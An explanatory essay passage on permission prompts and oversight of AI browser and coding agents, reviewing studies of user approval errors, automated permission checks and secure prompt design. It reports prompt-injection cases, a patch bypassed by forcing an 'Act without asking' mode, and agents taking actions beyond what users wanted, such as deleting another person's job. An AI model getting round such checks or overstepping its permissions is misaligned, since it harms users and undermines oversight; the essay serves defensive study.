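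Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it differently is uncertain. The last design reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the one before it, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The last design didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

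Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in everyday use, where unsafe requests are much rarer and the user is trying to get something else done.

### Watching the agent work

People who supervise an agent may notice a problem that no permission prompt covers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision with 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are website designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In one example, an agent that was subscribing to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising, because it treated this as necessary to complete the task.

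Agents that people could watch and override avoided more of the manipulation than agents working alone. But the supervisors' attention narrowed, their mental workload increased, and some of the manipulative designs still worked.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants readily identified visibly faulty results but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. A well-designed attack would probably be silent too, like Zenity's invitation attack on Comet, where the user saw a normal reply. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied attacks in which a compromised agent deceives its user. Its experiment with 303 participants found significant weaknesses, which it attributes to cognitive biases and mistaken ideas about how agents work.

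A clearer record of the agent's steps may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

### Predicting what the user would allow

If people can't review every request carefully, a program might answer the routine ones for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses a person's earlier decisions about sharing data to predict later ones. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. The choices were to share always, share once, refuse once or never share.

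The system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and personal details, such as their age and how much they value privacy. A separate program finds people who made similar choices and predicts what this person would decide. The language model uses those predictions only when the program assigns them high confidence.

The researchers tested the system on 7,563 "always" or "never" decisions from 181 people, and it predicted 85.1 percent correctly. Participants had allowed 5,244 of these requests, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69 percent of the time. When the system had no earlier decisions from a person, it was right 66.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than a program that granted every request.

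It also granted 15.2 percent of the requests that participants had refused, which is a high rate if the data is sensitive. When the researchers counted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but these covered only about a quarter of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

The system was least accurate on some of the data that matters most in a browser. It correctly predicted only 59.1 percent of decisions about payment details, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. This is safer than allowing requests they would have refused, but it would leave the user with more prompts.

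A system that correctly predicts a user's decision can also repeat the user's mistake. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed a piece of data, they shared the data 78 percent of the time. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether a system could predict decisions about clicking, buying or deleting. Wu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and recommend asking the user when its confidence is low.

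### Asking only about serious actions

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. A browser might let the agent fill a cart but ask before it pays. Claude Code's automated check similarly focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocks these actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

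Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early test in which this check blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic therefore advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

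In Claude Code, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has retrieved, so text planted by an attacker can't reach the check directly. A click is hard to interpret without seeing the page, so in Claude in Chrome the check has access to the latest screenshot, which may contain planted text. Google faced the same trade-off with its User Alignment Critic.

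Serious actions also don't always look serious, since merely opening a web address can leak private data.

An agent needs to ask for permission less often when there is a firm limit on what it can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, where it could act freely within fixed boundaries, cut the number of permission prompts by 84 percent. Restricting a browser agent to a few websites could also reduce the number of prompts, although they would still be useful for serious actions on those sites.

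### Prompts the agent can't alter

A prompt also fails if the agent can rewrite it or approve it on the user's behalf. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend a secure user interface to ensure that only a real person can take certain sensitive actions. For a bank transfer, this would require at least the following:

1. The browser draws the prompt outside the web page, where the page's code can't change it.
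2. The recipient and amount come from the actual request, not from the agent's description.
3. The browser accepts only the user's own click or keystroke, and rejects input from the agent.
4. The approval applies only to that request. If the recipient or amount changes afterwards, the browser asks again.

Hossain and colleagues take a similar approach to the second and fourth requirements. Their system records the agent's calls and tracks which files each new file came from, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. The violations it missed would not appear in the permission prompt, so even a record made independently of the agent can give the user a false sense of safety. CELLMATE's consent dialog likewise shows policy descriptions written in advance, which a web page can't rewrite during the task.

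The third requirement is harder to meet if the agent controls the whole computer. The agent could presumably click the browser's permission prompt as easily as a button on a page, so the operating system would have to distinguish the agent's input from the user's.

The setting that turns off permission prompts also needs protection. According to AI Central, Anthropic's patch for ClaudeBleed added permission prompts, but researchers got around them within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode.

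### Mistakes, preferences and responsibility

Permission prompts can also help users catch mistakes that no attacker caused. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared computer system. The agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A prompt that named the job and its owner would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake.

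Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans to get better code rather than to avoid a danger, but they evidently don't approve them automatically. Omitting the plan from Claude's newer browser panel is therefore a loss, at least for users who would have read it.

Asking the user during a task can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirmations at intermediate points reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. For example, correcting a wrong hotel date early is easier than redoing the whole booking.

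Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that requests for confirmation often stopped their simple injections. Unlike most users, they were watching for trouble, but a prompt at least gives an attentive user a chance to refuse.

Some choices also have no answer that suits everyone. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed strongly about sharing account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers. A fixed rule would override many people's preferences, even if the model made no mistakes and nobody attacked it.

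Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including messages, purchases and changes to data. People who bear the losses have a strong claim to decide what the agent may do. But if a company knows that people approve nearly every permission request, asking them may do more to shift the blame for an attack than to prevent it.
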